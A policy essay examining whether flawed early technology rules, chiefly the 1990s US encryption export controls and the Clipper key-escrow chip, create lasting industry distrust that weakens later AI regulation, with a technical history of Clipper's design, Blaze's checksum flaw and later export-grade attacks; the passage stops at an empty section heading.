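# Do Technically Naive Early Regulations Breed Lasting Industry Resistance to AI Oversight?

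## The claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold

Governments often write their first rules for a new technology before they understand it well. One argument in technology policy holds that such rules do damage long after they are gone, because a rule based on a technical mistake leads an industry to distrust its regulators, and that distrust weakens later, better-justified rules. People who apply this argument to artificial intelligence (AI) often point to the United States in the 1990s, when the federal government restricted exports of strong encryption and promoted an encryption chip whose keys federal agencies would hold. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early report on AI policy, listed export controls on cryptography among historical cautionary examples of poor regulation.

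### Encryption, export rules and AI models

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number whose length is measured in bits, and each added bit doubles how many possible keys an eavesdropper would have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many, so a legal cap on key length in effect limits how hard a message is to break. Under key escrow, a third party such as a government agency keeps copies of the keys, and investigators with a court order can use them to read the messages.

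An export control is a legal requirement to get government permission before sending a product, software or technical knowledge abroad or sharing it with foreign nationals, even within the country. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, describe how Peter Junger, an American law professor, wrote a simple encryption program to show his students and then realised that he might need a licence to teach it, because his classes often included foreign students. The controls also affected what Americans could buy. Manufacturers faced limits on the encryption they could export but not on what they could sell at home, and often made only the weaker product, known as export-grade encryption, for both markets.

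Like encryption software, a trained AI model can cross a border as a file. The model consists of numbers called weights, and whoever has a copy of them can run it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI export controls, bases its comparison with encryption largely on the fact that copying costs almost nothing.

The encryption dispute ran for about a quarter of a century. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely over an open network without first meeting to agree on a secret key. The same year the government announced a public cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES). In 1993 the Clinton administration introduced the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption chip with key escrow. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw in it in 1994, and few people ever used the chip. Officials then tried escrow in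 software, and for a time offered to let companies export stronger encryption if they agreed to retain the keys. A 1996 executive order moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's control list. According to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (2015), a history of the dispute from the think tank New America, the White House announced in September 1999 the end of virtually all limits on exporting retail encryption products, whatever their key length. The old controls had largely gone by 2000.

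### The four steps

The claim that early mistakes breed lasting resistance is a chain:

1. A rule rests on a false belief about how the technology works, how widely it is available, or whether anyone can carry the rule out. Such a rule is technically naive.
2. The companies and engineers whom the rule binds conclude that the regulator is incompetent or acting in bad faith.
3. They go on believing this after the government has repealed or replaced the rule.
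4. A later and better rule ends up weaker than it would otherwise have been, because of that belief.

The claim holds only if all four steps are true. If each step has an 80 percent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all four are true is only about 41 percent.

The claim requires that early regulators held a false belief about the technology, but a rule can work badly even if they didn't. New America notes that the US government had a strong incentive to keep export controls to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad. An official who knows that foreigners will eventually get strong encryption, and wants to delay that, is not naive, however much the rule costs American firms.

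Accusing a regulator of incompetence is also different from accusing it of bad faith. Matt Blaze recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that critics asked almost immediately why criminals would use encryption the government had said it could decrypt. They also asked why anyone should trust a cipher designed in secret by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. The first question is about whether officials had thought the plan through, and an agency can answer it by hiring better engineers. Better engineers at the NSA would not have reassured people who suspected a hidden weakness in the cipher. Both accusations damage legitimacy, meaning the belief among people bound by a rule that the regulator had the right to make it and did so competently and fairly.

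Some people do hold on to such judgments. *NSA's Clint Brooks retrospective on key escrow*, a message on a cryptography mailing list, looks back on the failed escrow effort and argues that an agency as capable as the NSA claimed to be should have foreseen what defeated its plan. But this is only one view among cryptographers. For the claim to hold, a company has to keep the belief through decades of staff turnover, and a company founded after 2000 has to inherit it from somebody, such as an older engineer or a trade association.

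The hardest condition to establish is that distrust made a later rule weaker, since nobody can observe the rule that a trusted regulator would have got. *Regulating Contested Reality* (Foley, 2019) describes an episode that shows the difficulty. In the late 1970s the NSA tried to restrain academic research on cryptography, and the researchers took their case to the press. A study group of more than twenty people from government, industry and universities then agreed, with one dissenter, on a voluntary system in which researchers would send papers to the NSA before publication. By 1982 they had sent twenty-five, without mishap. This system was weaker than the mandatory review that the NSA's director had originally wanted. But the Justice Department had concluded in 1980 that the existing regulations were unconstitutional when applied to publications, which was reason enough for a voluntary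 system even without distrust. Researchers who had just fought the agency were also now cooperating with it.

A first fight over regulation can also leave an organised opposition behind. New America reports that many of the groups and individuals who had rallied against Clipper later mobilised against the export controls. A coalition that already has members and experience can resist the next proposal more easily, and this would weaken later rules even if the companies involved had no opinion of the regulator's competence.

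### Three ways for a rule to be wrong

Officials may misunderstand how the technology works and restrict one tool while allowing another that a programmer can convert into it. In the early 1990s, American export rules restricted encryption but allowed one-way hash functions, which let a recipient check that nobody has altered a file. Jarvis and Martin report that Daniel Bernstein thought this silly and wrote a simple program, Snuffle, that converted an exportable hash function into an encryption tool.

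A mistake about availability is different, because officials may understand a product well and still not know who has it. The government had published the design of DES so that American companies could use it, but foreign companies could read it too. Foley describes how foreign companies built their own versions while export restrictions held back the American ones.

Some rules are also impossible to enforce. Philip Zimmermann's free encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), was legal to distribute inside the United States, but sending it abroad without a licence was a federal crime. It spread around the world quickly anyway. US Customs opened an investigation in 1993, and in 1996 prosecutors announced, without saying why, that they would bring no charges.

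A confusion about hash functions is wrong from the start, but a belief about availability can be true when officials adopt it and false five years later. AI rules also rest on premises that can become false. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that American controls on advanced chips and on exports of closed model weights rested on the assumption that ever larger training runs were the main route to more capable models, and argues that this had become an open question. Anyone who calls such a rule naive has to show that the premise was false when officials adopted it, or that they kept it after the evidence had turned against it.

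### Distrust or cost

An alternative explanation is that companies resist rules that cost them money, whatever their experience with earlier rules. If so, a flawed first rule could precede a fierce fight over the next one without causing it. Jarvis and Martin explain the end of key escrow in a similar way, attributing it mainly to the industry's argument that key escrow would curtail global growth.

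Encryption export controls are a difficult case for telling the two explanations apart, because the controls were expensive and many engineers also thought they were foolish. By the mid-1990s, experts were projecting billions of dollars in losses. Both explanations predict that industry would oppose a costly rule issued by a distrusted agency.

The distrust and interest explanations predict different responses when a distrusted agency imposes a cheap rule or a respected agency imposes an expensive one. If an agency with a bad reputation asks a company to file a two-page form once a year, the company should fight the form if distrust drives resistance, perhaps because it expects worse rules to follow, but fill it in if cost does. If a respected agency imposes an expensive rule, the interest explanation predicts a fight and the distrust explanation a milder response. Moving the same rule from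 a distrusted agency to a trusted one should reduce opposition only if distrust was causing it. If distrust matters, a new company with no history should also resist less than an established one facing the same costs, unless it has absorbed the older company's grievances.

Companies' public statements reveal little about whether distrust or cost drives their resistance. A firm concerned only with cost has every reason to say "the regulator does not understand our technology", because that is a more presentable argument than "this will hurt our sales". Distrust can also affect the cost estimate, since a company that thinks its regulator incompetent will expect the rule to expand or be misapplied. Conduct is better evidence, and the early response to the Clipper chip offers some. According to Foley, academics vehemently opposed the chip while industry leaders supported it and agreed to make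 or sell compatible products, because escrowed keys would have let the government ease export restrictions and open a new market. That favours the interest explanation, because the NSA's record was the same for everyone and those with sales to gain overlooked it. New America, however, counts industry leaders among those who objected immediately. Companies probably differed, and Jarvis and Martin mention that commercial incentives encouraged AT&T, the telephone company, to adopt escrow.

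### A version from inside an AI company

Jack Clark was working at OpenAI in 2019 when it built GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text. Worried about fake news articles, impersonation and spam, the company published a warning and at first released only part of the technology. In 2024 Clark, by then at Anthropic, the AI company he co-founded, looked back on the decision in *Import AI 375*, an issue of his newsletter. He wrote that the misuses on OpenAI's list had all happened, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later, and with less effect than he had expected. The partial release also annoyed people. Some saw it as marketing and others as an affront to academic norms, and several groups built and released comparable models. Clark suspects that fewer would have done so if OpenAI had simply published the model.

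His general lesson is that people who know a technology well can often foresee what it will do, but have a poor record of predicting when, at what scale and how severely. Policymakers who depart from existing norms because of such a forecast should expect a counterreaction. He also thinks holding the technology back would have been futile. He cites an estimate that training GPT-2 cost $50,000 in 2019 and puts the 2024 cost at about $250. Willison (2024), a programmer, puts it at about $20 in *GPT-2 five years later*, a note on the essay. The drop in cost is evidence against controls on a fixed level of ability. It is weaker evidence against rules for frontier models, since entering large-scale training cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the same issue of the newsletter.

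The GPT-2 story is partial evidence for the four-step claim. A company made the decision, not a regulator, and Clark's view of how many copies would otherwise have appeared is, by his own account, a suspicion. The story gives some support to the idea that a mistimed precaution provokes people, but it doesn't show whether the provocation lasts or weakens anything later.

Clark also argued that "policy is a ratchet": governments rarely give power back, so they will keep at least the powers they receive today. Proposals to put expiry dates on AI laws answer this worry. The ratchet argument is hard to reconcile with the one about backlash, because if powers only accumulate, a bad early rule leaves the regulator stronger. The encryption controls, which Washington largely gave up, are a counterexample to the ratchet. The two arguments could both hold if old laws stay on the books while new ones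 fail, but a critic who uses both against the same AI bill should say which outcome to expect. In practice, Clark treated both as reasons to avoid licences for AI developers and to prefer measures that would be useful in any future, above all government monitoring of what AI systems can do.

By March 2025 Clark was applying the idea to particular measures. He warned in *Import AI 405* (Clark, 2025) that if governments required outside testing of models before release and the danger turned out to be distant, the expense and friction could create "blowback". The 2024 debate over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, had felt to him like a preview. He also feared that laboratories forced into extreme security would later abandon it as onerous, and that loud warnings about misuses that never arrived would lead people to ignore later ones. Only the worry about false alarms is strictly about distrust.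 A laboratory that drops security because it is a nuisance is responding to the burden. SB 1047 is also a doubtful example, because no state yet had such a law in force, so the bill's opponents cannot have been reacting to an earlier one that failed.

Waiting also has risks, as Clark acknowledged in the same piece. He had been advocating "no regret" steps, such as building up independent testing and helping AI developers secure their systems, but he wrote that these would "almost certainly not" be enough if powerful AI arrived in late 2026 or 2027. An early rule that somewhat weakens later rules can still be worth having if it prevents harm in the meantime, or if the danger comes before anyone has written the better rule. Delay by itself also doesn't make regulators more competent, since they learn part of what they need to know by supervising companies.

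Clark's position has since changed. In October 2026 he told the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that the year had brought convincing evidence of a drastic, AI-driven acceleration in science and technology, and he published the speech as *Import AI 477* (2026). The day before, he had compared letting AI companies operate without robust legislation to letting a race car loose at night without brakes, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Co-Founder Renews Call For Robust Regulation of Frontier AI* (2026). In November, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). These statements are consistent with Clark's 2024 essay, in which he conceded that significant regulation might be necessary if the technology kept scaling as its builders expected. His forecast changed, which changes what his argument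 implies about when to regulate. Legislators cannot wait for the forecast to settle, because writing a law takes time and staffing an agency takes longer.

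## What the 1990s encryption rules got wrong technically

The NSA, whose staff understood cryptography as well as almost anyone, designed the Clipper chip and advised on the 40-bit export limit. It is therefore odd that these are the usual examples of technically naive rules. The charge that the government didn't understand the technology fits some parts of the policy much better than others.

### How the Clipper chip worked

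In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged in between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with DES. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the NSA "hurriedly" drew up an alternative, as Blaze recounts in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*. AT&T agreed to replace DES with the NSA's chip, and in return the government promised to buy a large number of the devices, which sold for over $1,000 each.

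Denning and Smid, in *Key Escrowing Today*, an article from September 1994, describe the system from the inside. Dorothy Denning had reviewed the classified design for the government, and Miles Smid managed the escrow programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. The system worked like this:

1. In a secure facility, staff programmed each chip with a 32-bit serial number, an 80-bit "unit key" that belonged to that chip alone, and an 80-bit "family key" that all the chips shared.
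2. A computer split the unit key into two components, one for each of two escrow agents, NIST and a division of the Treasury Department. Each component was itself 80 bits long. A bit of the unit key was 1 where the components differed and 0 where they matched, so one component without the other gave away nothing.
3. When two people made a secure call, their devices agreed on a fresh 80-bit session key, and the chips encrypted the conversation with a cipher called Skipjack.
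4. Each chip also sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. This contained the session key (encrypted with the unit key), the serial number and a 16-bit checksum, and the chip encrypted the whole block with the family key. The chip at the other end would not decrypt anything until it had received a valid field.
5. Investigators with legal authority for a wiretap, normally a court order, intercepted the call and used the family key to read the serial number. They sent that number to both escrow agents with a certificate of their authority. The two components gave them the unit key, the unit key gave them the session key, and the session key gave them the conversation.

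Skipjack was the most carefully built part. The NSA began designing it in 1987, using techniques that dated back more than forty years, and let five outside cryptographers examine it. In *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) found no significant risk that anyone would break it by trying every key in the next 30 to 40 years. They reasoned that a Skipjack key is 24 bits longer than a DES key, so if the cost of computing halves every eighteen months, Skipjack would become as cheap to break as DES was in 1993 after 24 halvings, or 36 years.

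The review was limited because the five reviewers had about a month, relied heavily on the NSA's own evaluation, and included an AT&T employee who was working on the chip's use in the company's telephone device. Academics who studied Skipjack after the NSA published it in 1998 were less impressed. *Initial Observations on Skipjack* (1999) concluded that the design lacked a large margin of safety. That year, Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir also published an attack on 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds, though it was only slightly faster than trying every key. Nobody has published a practical break of the full cipher.

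The Skipjack algorithm was kept secret because anyone who knew how it worked could build a compatible device that left out the escrow. NIST called a classified algorithm "essential" for this reason in *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), the notice that adopted the system as a voluntary federal standard. According to Brickell and colleagues, Skipjack would have been just as hard to break if it had been public. Secrecy ruled out software versions, so every user needed a special chip. It also put a time limit on the scheme, since the notice estimated that the chip's defences would hold for one to four years against a specialised laboratory spending $1 million to $4 million, which many governments could afford.

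### The 16-bit checksum

The outside reviewers had put off judging the rest of the system because officials were still designing it, and Blaze found his flaw in that part. He worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, and the NSA had given him samples of a later product, a plug-in computer card for encrypting email and files. He asked how such a device could force its user to send a genuine access field.

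A checksum is a short number that a device calculates from the rest of a message so that the receiver can detect tampering. The receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could check whether the checksum was correct but not whether the encrypted session key inside the field was real. A 16-bit checksum has 2^16, or 65,536, possible values, so about one random string in 65,536 will pass.

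Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, generated random 128-bit strings and used his own card to test them. Each test took about 38 milliseconds, and success took an average of 65,536 tries, or about 42 minutes. A user would have a 63 percent chance of success within that time and a 95 percent chance within about two hours. Sixty cards together would bring the average down to under 45 seconds. The user could then send messages to people with unmodified cards at the full strength of Skipjack, while an investigator who opened the access field would find random bits where the serial number and session key should have been. Blaze built a working version for encrypted file storage.

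If both people wanted to cheat, the receiver's device could generate its own access field and feed it back to itself, so the sender never had to transmit one. This method was even easier because it took no search, but it did not work with someone who followed the rules.

NIST replied on 2 June 1994, in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, that government researchers had "recognized and accepted" that a determined user could defeat the access feature. The statement said the attack took 28 minutes, the figure in Blaze's draft. According to *Matt Blaze's Clipper attack* (1994), a summary Blaze's colleague Steven Bellovin posted the same day, that figure assumed 32,768 tries at 50 milliseconds each. Random guessing needs twice as many tries on average, and Blaze's final paper used the larger number.

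In a technical fact sheet, NIST (1994) explained why the checksum was 16 bits long. Equipment makers had opposed any checksum, because on a noisy line a single wrong bit in the field could stop a call from connecting. They eventually accepted one on condition that the whole field stayed within 128 bits. The encrypted session key took 80 bits and the serial number 32, which left 16 for the checksum. An early design had given the serial number only 25 bits, too few to accommodate several manufacturers. NIST described Blaze's attacks as "fully understood at the time of initial chip design".

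This is a reasonable defence for telephones. Blaze acknowledged that nobody would wait 42 minutes for a call to connect, and Denning and Smid add that the AT&T device had no outside connection for testing guesses and timed out if a valid field did not arrive quickly. Email and stored files are different because a user can leave the search running in the background. NIST replied in June that the NSA had already built extra safeguards into the production cards. But Blaze had sent the NSA a draft in April, so NIST's reply doesn't settle whether the NSA had planned the safeguards before reading it.

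The 128-bit limit was also less of a constraint than NIST suggested. Blaze describes an idea from discussions with Bellovin, which was to put only 64 of the session key's 80 bits in the field and use the space saved to lengthen the checksum from 16 bits to 32. An investigator would have to search for the missing key bits, but Blaze thought this would add a few seconds at most with suitable hardware. At the speed Blaze measured, a user with one card would need about five years to forge the longer checksum. The designers probably did know about the attack, as NIST maintained, but a better compromise seems to have been available within the limit.

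### Forty bits

Until late 1996, American companies could readily export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were 40 bits or shorter. The table below shows how long a computer making a million guesses a second takes to try every key of a given length. On average, it finds the right key in half that time.

| Key length | Where it applied | Number of keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
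| 40 bits | Export limit until 1996 | 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| 56 bits | DES | 72 quadrillion | 2,300 years |
| 64 bits | Limit in the 1995 escrow proposal | 18 quintillion | 585,000 years |
| 80 bits | Skipjack | 1.2 septillion | 38 billion years |

The first row is the number of possible 40-bit keys, 2^40 or 1,099,511,627,776, divided by one million guesses a second. The result is about 1.1 million seconds, or about 12.7 days. The work can be split evenly among machines, so a hundred computers, each making a million guesses a second, would get through every 40-bit key in about three hours, but would still need 23 years for DES.

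In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher at INRIA, the French national computer science institute, answered a public challenge by decrypting a test session from the export version of Netscape's web browser. He used spare time on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines, which together tried about 850,000 keys a second. They found the right key after eight days, having searched a little over half the possibilities. Netscape's American version used 128-bit keys, too many for the same machines to search in the lifetime of the universe.

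Short keys were quickly becoming easier to break. In January 1996, Blaze and six other specialists estimated in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* that a $400 programmable chip could find a 40-bit key in about five hours. They recommended at least 75 bits for new systems and 90 for information that had to stay secret for twenty years. According to Jarvis and Martin, the government offered that October to let companies export 56-bit encryption for two years if they committed to building key recovery into future products. Before the two years were up, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours.

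The 40-bit limit served its purpose, which was to keep keys short enough for an agency to search when it wanted to read foreign traffic. Its weak point was the assumption that few others could run the same search, which was false by the summer of 1995. That August, according to a discussion paper for a meeting with industry (NIST, 1995), the administration proposed to allow exports of encryption software with keys of up to 64 bits if approved agents held copies of the keys. This cap is harder to explain, because key length doesn't matter to an investigator who already has the key. It was probably meant to guard against users who found a way around the escrow, as Blaze had the year before.

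### Weak keys that outlived the rule

A browser and a website start a secure connection by agreeing on a type of encryption. In the 1990s, developers added export-grade options to this negotiation so that programs sold abroad could connect to everyone else's. Many developers left the options in place after the government lifted the limits. Removing them could have cut off old software, and modern browsers were not supposed to choose them anyway.

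The export rules had also capped some public keys at 512 bits. Public keys have to be much longer than ordinary cipher keys, because an attacker can break them by solving a mathematical problem instead of trying every value. With RSA, a widely used public-key system, the problem is to find the two prime numbers multiplied together to make the key. Finding them for a 512-bit key took a major research effort in the 1990s, but by 2015 it took several hours and about $100 of rented computing.

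In March 2015 Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues at INRIA, Microsoft Research and other institutions disclosed an attack they called FREAK. An attacker who controls part of the network alters the browser's opening message so that it requests export-grade encryption. A server that still supports it replies with a 512-bit RSA key. Several major browsers had a bug that made them accept the weak key even though they had not requested it. The attacker then factors the key and can read or change the traffic between browser and server. The team demonstrated the attack on the NSA's public website.

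Two months later David Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues described a related attack, Logjam, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015). Logjam targeted the export-grade version of Diffie-Hellman, a method two computers use to agree on a shared key. It exploited a weakness in the connection protocol itself, so it didn't depend on a browser bug. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of computation on that prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute.

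The DROWN attack followed in March 2016. Nimrod Aviram and colleagues found that many servers still supported SSL version 2, a protocol from 1995 that included 40-bit export ciphers. An attacker could send such a server thousands of specially built messages and learn enough to decrypt a modern connection that used the same RSA key. The general version of the attack took less than eight hours and cost $440. A bug in some versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, made a much faster version possible.

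The researchers' scans when they disclosed the attacks found these shares of secure websites vulnerable:

| Attack | Among the million most popular sites | Among all sites with certificates that browsers trust |
|---|---|---|
| FREAK (2015) | 12.2% | 36.7% |
| Logjam (2015) | 8.4% | 3.4% |
| DROWN (2016) | 25% | 22% |

DROWN affected 33 percent of all secure web servers, including those whose certificates browsers don't trust. The figures are for exposed servers, and nobody knows how many people lost data. Programmers who wrote faulty browsers and administrators who left a twenty-year-old protocol running are also partly to blame. But without the export rule, developers would have had little reason to put deliberately breakable ciphers into web software. An engineer who spent part of 2015 removing them had a new reason to resent a policy that had ended about fifteen years earlier.

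### What government access adds to the risk

Clipper's designers knew critics would worry about abuse of the escrowed keys and built in a good deal of protection. Two agencies held the key components, no official could do another's job, and Denning and Smid describe audit records at every stage. Denning and Smid called the remaining risk of unauthorised access "negligible", but also wrote that they were not assessing how effective the safeguards were.

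*The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) set out the technical case against all such schemes. Diffie, Blaze and Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA, were among the eleven who wrote it. They argued mainly that a recovery system creates a second route to the message that the people communicating don't control. Whoever guards that route can make mistakes, take bribes or have the keys stolen. An agent that holds more keys is also a more valuable target for thieves.

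A second argument was that escrow left old messages exposed. Two computers can agree on a session key for one conversation and destroy it afterward, so that someone who later steals either computer cannot read what was said. Engineers call this forward secrecy. Escrow undermines it because some means of decrypting the conversation must be kept. The problem was acute with Clipper because a chip's unit key never changed. One commenter on the proposed standard warned that anyone who obtained a unit key could decrypt everything the device had ever encrypted or ever would. NIST did not dispute this, but replied that procedures would control the keys and that later designs could add technical protection.

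Abelson and colleagues also thought in 1997 that the government had underestimated the task. The interim version of Clipper's escrow system kept encrypted key components on floppy disks, which escrow officers carried to investigators by hand. NIST estimated that even this would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. A general system would have to cover thousands of products, serve police forces in many countries, and deliver keys within hours, day or night, without the user noticing. Businesses wanted much less. A company may need a spare key to its stored files in case an employee leaves, but it has little use for a spare key to a phone call that has ended. In a passage that Jarvis and Martin quote, Abelson and colleagues called a secure general system "far beyond the experience and current competency of the field", though they did not argue that it was impossible.

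Most of the same group returned to the subject in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), after the FBI's director had called for access to encrypted phones. Forward secrecy was common practice by then, so an access requirement would have removed a protection already in use. Many systems had also begun using a single key both to hide a message and to prove that nobody had altered it. An investigator given that key, or anyone who stole it, could forge messages as well as read them. It was also unclear which governments would get access to a product sold in a hundred countries. *Keys Under Doormats* cites a case in Greece, where intruders used a mobile network's wiretapping functions to spy on the prime minister and about a hundred other people in 2004 and 2005.

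A more recent case supports them. In 2024 American officials disclosed that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into US telephone companies and copied information subject to court-ordered surveillance requests.

Supporters of access reply that the industry already guards very valuable keys. Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect, made this argument in 2018, when he proposed that phone makers protect unlocking keys the way they protect the keys used to approve software updates. His critics answered that a company uses an update key rarely and under close supervision, while police would want phones unlocked thousands of times a year. Both sides accept that access adds some risk, but they disagree about how much and about whether the benefit to investigations justifies it.

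### What the designers knew

Officials had heard most of the objections before they adopted the Clipper standard, so ignorance alone may not explain its technical flaws. NIST received 320 comments on the proposal, and nearly all those from industry and individuals opposed it. Some complained that software would be cheaper than a special chip. NIST replied that software is easy to alter, which makes secure escrow in software hard to build, and that it had invited companies to work on the problem.

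When asked why criminals would use such a system, NIST replied only that the administration wanted to encourage widespread use. Jarvis and Martin's interview with Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel from 1992 to 1994, helps explain this answer. Baker recalled that the agency expected criminals, terrorists and Zimmermann to write their own encryption, but wasn't very worried because it believed small developers would make mistakes it could exploit. It wanted to keep strong encryption out of large companies' products, where people would use it without thinking.

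Relying on criminals to use escrowed phones was a coherent strategy. Many criminals talk on ordinary telephones even though wiretaps are common knowledge, and some would also have used an escrowed phone if that was what the shop sold. But the strategy depended on escrowed products becoming the default, and a voluntary standard built on special hardware was a poor way to achieve that. Encryption in software costs almost nothing per copy, and Blaze argues in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the market would never have accepted Clipper's added expense, even if the chip had worked perfectly. The FBI seems to have seen this problem early. A classified report it wrote in 1992, which Jarvis and Martin cite, called for a ban on encryption that police could not decrypt in real time. The administration promised not to seek such a law, so its plan depended on nearly everyone choosing to take part.

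The clearest false belief behind the Clipper plan was therefore about buyers. Baker told Jarvis and Martin that "nobody relies on [the] NSA for market studies", although he was explaining why the agency could not rebut industry's claims about foreign customers.

Haste caused some of the other problems. The NSA had years to work on Skipjack, but it drew up the escrow plan in response to one company's product. According to Denning and Smid, staff began programming chips in September 1993, but until the following spring there was no procedure for releasing the keys and investigators had no machine to decrypt calls. NIST also conceded that the chip's original design criteria had not included a technical way to require both escrow agents to take part, so officials had to rely on administrative controls.

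Secrecy made deliberate choices look like mistakes. Outsiders knew about the 16-bit checksum, and Ken Shirriff had pointed out on an internet forum in January 1994 that it might be guessable. But NIST explained the negotiations over the 128-bit limit only after Blaze's finding had reached the front page of the New York Times. The government later chose a replacement for DES through an open competition, where designers had to defend such decisions in public before anyone adopted the result. This complicates the claim that technically naive rules cause lasting distrust, because engineers can also conclude that a regulator is incompetent when it makes a deliberate trade-off and keeps the reasons to itself.

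If the export controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption, they are an even weaker example of technical ignorance. Jarvis and Martin report that in 1993 a software trade group counted 143 encryption products from foreign suppliers and 133 from American ones. People around the world still used 40-bit browsers for several years afterwards, so the controls partly succeeded as a delay but left those users with weak security.

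NIST also argued that Clipper did what its designers intended, giving users strong encryption while preserving lawful wiretaps, and that in June 1994 no other available technology did both. The agency added that anyone who wanted to avoid surveillance was unlikely to bother with Blaze's method, since buying a device without escrow was simpler. This was a fair reply to Blaze, but in making it NIST conceded the critics' point that criminals would simply use something else.

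Baker's own defence was that unrestricted encryption would help criminals. In *Don't Worry Be Happy*, a June 1994 essay for Wired, he described a suspected child abuser in California who had encrypted his files with PGP so that police could not read them. He presented the case as a sign of what was to come, and has since maintained that the agency's warnings about criminal use proved right. Blaze's later *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* found little sign of this in the government's wiretap statistics. Investigators encountered encryption in six of the 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and it did not prevent them from getting evidence in any of those cases. Blaze argued that police had adapted by getting the messages or the keys from the computers at either end.

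Those numbers are weaker evidence against Baker than they look. They cover only wiretaps that investigators chose to seek, and leave out seized computers like the one in his example. They also predate Apple's and Google's 2014 announcements that their phones would encrypt stored data by default, which New America describes as the start of a new dispute with the FBI. Baker was right that criminals would use strong encryption and that it would sometimes defeat the police. But the man in his example used free software he could have got whether or not AT&T put a Clipper chip in its telephones.

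## Who defeated key escrow, and why

The Clinton administration kept promoting key escrow long after the Clipper chip had failed to sell, and gave it up only around the end of 1997. That decision is an important example for the distrust explanation if the administration made it because engineers and companies no longer believed what officials told them about encryption, or for the interest explanation if the reason was that escrow threatened American sales abroad.

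### Eleven interviews

In a study published in *Intelligence and National Security* in October 2024, Jarvis and Martin tried to find out why key escrow was defeated. They requested interviews with 55 officials, executives, campaigners and academics who had taken part in the dispute, and 11 agreed. Each answered the same questions by video in early 2021, starting with their role and the main reason the policy ended. Later questions covered the influence of industry, private cryptographers and lawsuits by digital rights groups.

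Earlier writing had suggested four causes of key escrow's defeat: knowledge of cryptography had spread outside government, plaintiffs were challenging the encryption rules in court, Congress could not agree on a law, and companies feared that escrow would shut them out of foreign markets. Jarvis and Martin concluded that the companies' fear mattered most.

Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's interagency committee on encryption from 1993 to 1997, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". Dorothy Denning, who had defended Clipper in public, thought industry had played perhaps the largest part. William Reinsch, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department, didn't believe in a single cause, but recalled that everybody knew the plan could not work if companies didn't want it to. Baker, the NSA's former general counsel, thought privacy groups and academics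 won because Silicon Valley was on their side, and doubted they could have won alone.

Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, disagreed that industry was a big influence. He credited the court rulings against the export rules and the public anger about privacy behind them. Marc Rotenberg of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, also thought the rulings had been influential. Jarvis and Martin question whether George was in a position to see the lobbying. The same doubt applies to Baker, who left the NSA in 1994, about three years before the policy ended.

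Most of the other interviewees gave the courts little credit. McConnell said the policy papers his committee sent to the President, which the Justice Department reviewed, never mentioned the cases as relevant to key escrow. Interviewees also played down Zimmermann's PGP, which most people found too hard to use, and none named Blaze's discovery of the flaw in Clipper as the decisive event. Jarvis and Martin add that the government was still pursuing escrow three years after Blaze published.

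This differs from several earlier accounts. Foley wrote that Blaze's discovery "drove the last nail in the coffin". New America credits a coalition of industry groups, privacy advocates and technologists. In *NSA's Clint Brooks retrospective on key escrow*, John Gilmore attributes the scheme's death to how easily opponents could defeat the chip and to faster processors, which made software encryption practical. In 2003 Vandana Pednekar-Magal and Peter Shields argued that the White House dropped Clipper because it knew Congress would otherwise pass a bill to stop it.

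The disagreement arises partly because Foley was writing mainly about the chip, while Jarvis and Martin were writing about a policy that outlived it. The flaw could have helped end the chip without ending the policy. In July 1994, about seven weeks after Blaze's finding became public, Vice President Al Gore wrote to a member of Congress that the administration would work with industry on a cheaper escrow system. It would run in software, use an unclassified algorithm and let private companies hold keys. The letter appears in the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study that Congress had ordered. Gore's concessions dealt with price and secrecy, which critics had complained about before anyone knew of the flaw.

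The finding that Congress mattered little is less secure. Jarvis and Martin infer it partly from how little interviewees stressed Congress, but their list of questions did not mention Congress, while it asked about industry twice. Industry also put pressure on Congress. McConnell said that companies were very effective at building support there, and in September 1996 the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, told Congress that it strongly supported the SAFE Act, a bill to loosen export controls. None of the encryption bills of those years became law, but if the threat of one moved the White House, industry deserves some of the credit.

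### How the companies made their case

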